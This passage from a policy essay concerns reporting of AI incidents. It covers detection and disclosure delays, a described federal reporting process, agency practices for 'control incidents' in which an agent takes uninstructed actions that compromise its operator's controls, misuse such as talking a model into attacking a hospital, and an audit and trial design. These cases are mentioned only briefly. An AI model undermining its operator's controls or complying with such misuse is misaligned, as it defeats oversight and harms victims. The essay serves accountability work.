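The Medicare case missed the notification target by about a month. The police tip missed the detection target by at least six weeks, and the delay before detection was much longer than the delay between detection and notification. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the delay before detection. If the tip had been a reportable incident in California, Anthropic might have met the 15-day limit and still told the police more than two months after the event.

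Health agencies often miss the 7-1-7 target. In a retrospective study of 41 outbreaks in five countries, only about a quarter met all three parts. The target's main benefit is showing which step was slow. Companies could publish the same dates for each type of misuse. The start date would sometimes be a guess, because a fraudster's first request may look harmless. Even an estimate would distinguish a company that detects misuse late from one that discloses it late.

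These incidents only weakly support the companies' preference for acting on their own initiative. Companies did come forward without a clear duty to do so, and Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more in September while introducing a new internal reporting process. But the September disclosures came after two months of intense attention to the Hugging Face breach, and some disclosures followed a journalist's call. Companies may be less forthcoming about misuse that no outsider has noticed.

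### The federal process begun in October 2026

In response to Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. Days later, as Hoefer describes, the task force appointed Emil Michael, who oversees research at the War Department, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. But no federal statute clearly requires such reports, as Fischer and Presta point out.

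The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can quietly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Companies can share incidents and near misses with them.

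The practices centre on what the agencies call a "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an adversary's instructions were the primary cause. This exclusion makes sense for studying faulty agents, but it leaves out most misuse, such as a criminal talking a model into attacking a hospital.

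Misuse could still be reported through Michael's process, since the task force's wider remit includes hacks and jailbreaks. Much depends on whether the form lets a company report an event before it knows who gave the instructions. On the day Hugging Face announced its breach, nobody there could have chosen correctly between "control incident" and "misuse". A single form with a "cause unknown" option would keep some reports from being delayed until the cause is known, and others from going to the wrong office.

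### Who should hold the reports

Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Because of this legal risk, GovAI recommends safe harbours, and Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

Splitting each report in two would ease the problem. Within a day of suspecting serious harm, the company would send a short factual notice to whoever can limit the damage, such as the police, a national cybersecurity agency or the victim. The notice would cover what happened, when, and whether it is still going on. It would need to go to a named contact, which the Australian government did not have when OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox. A fuller account of causes and mistakes would follow within a few weeks and go to a body with no power to punish.

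In the United States, NIST would suit the second role better than a defence official or a state attorney general, because it sets standards and does not prosecute. It would need analysts who understand misuse, and a legal guarantee that courts and regulators could not use the reports themselves as evidence. Courts and regulators could still establish the same facts from logs and witnesses; otherwise, a company could protect any embarrassing fact by reporting it.

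Some details should stay confidential permanently: the identities of users and victims, methods that others could copy, and the exact settings of a company's monitors. The public should learn the type of misuse, the extent of the harm, and when the misuse happened, was detected and was reported. Deciding whether to name the company is harder. A reasonable rule would be to name companies when outsiders were harmed and publish only totals for near misses, since naming a company after every near miss would discourage reports. Withholding the name after people were hurt would put the company's interests above those of its customers.

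Secrecy can also hide an agency's inaction. If the agency receives three reports of a new fraud and does nothing, outsiders will not find out from an annual total. An inspector with access to the full files should therefore publish how long the agency took to act on the reports.

### Audits and a staggered trial

A rise in reports could come just as well from more misuse as from better reporting, so an auditor would have to measure directly what share of known cases companies report. The auditor would draw 200 confirmed misuse cases at random from a company's closed files and decide which ones met the criteria for reporting, without knowing which ones the company had reported. If 80 qualified and the company had reported 48 of them, its reporting rate would be 60%, give or take 11 percentage points. The auditor could use the same files to measure how long the company took to report.

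Staff who expect an audit may write down less, so the auditor should also sample raw flags from the monitors and interview reviewers privately. The interviews might matter most in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because the reviewers' advice may be missing from the file.

Comparing states would reveal little about how deadlines or fines affect reporting, because the same few developers will report to California, New York and Illinois, and the events that qualify should be extremely rare. Legal protection is easier to test among the many banks, cloud providers and firms that build AI agents. If 60 such firms agreed to take part, all of them would get the same short form and a promised reply. A random half would also get legal protection for reporting (a safe harbour) in the first year, and the rest would get it in the second. Auditors would measure what share of known cases each firm reported.

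With about 20 known cases per firm, the trial would cover 600 cases in each half. Cases from the same firm tend to be similar, so each half might provide only as much information as about 200 independent cases. That would still be enough to detect a rise in the reporting rate from 30% to 45%, with a margin of error of about nine points on the difference. If protection added little once everyone had an easy form, governments could leave liability as it is and concentrate on the form. If it raised reporting substantially, they would have good reason to offer the same protection to developers, who are too few for a trial.
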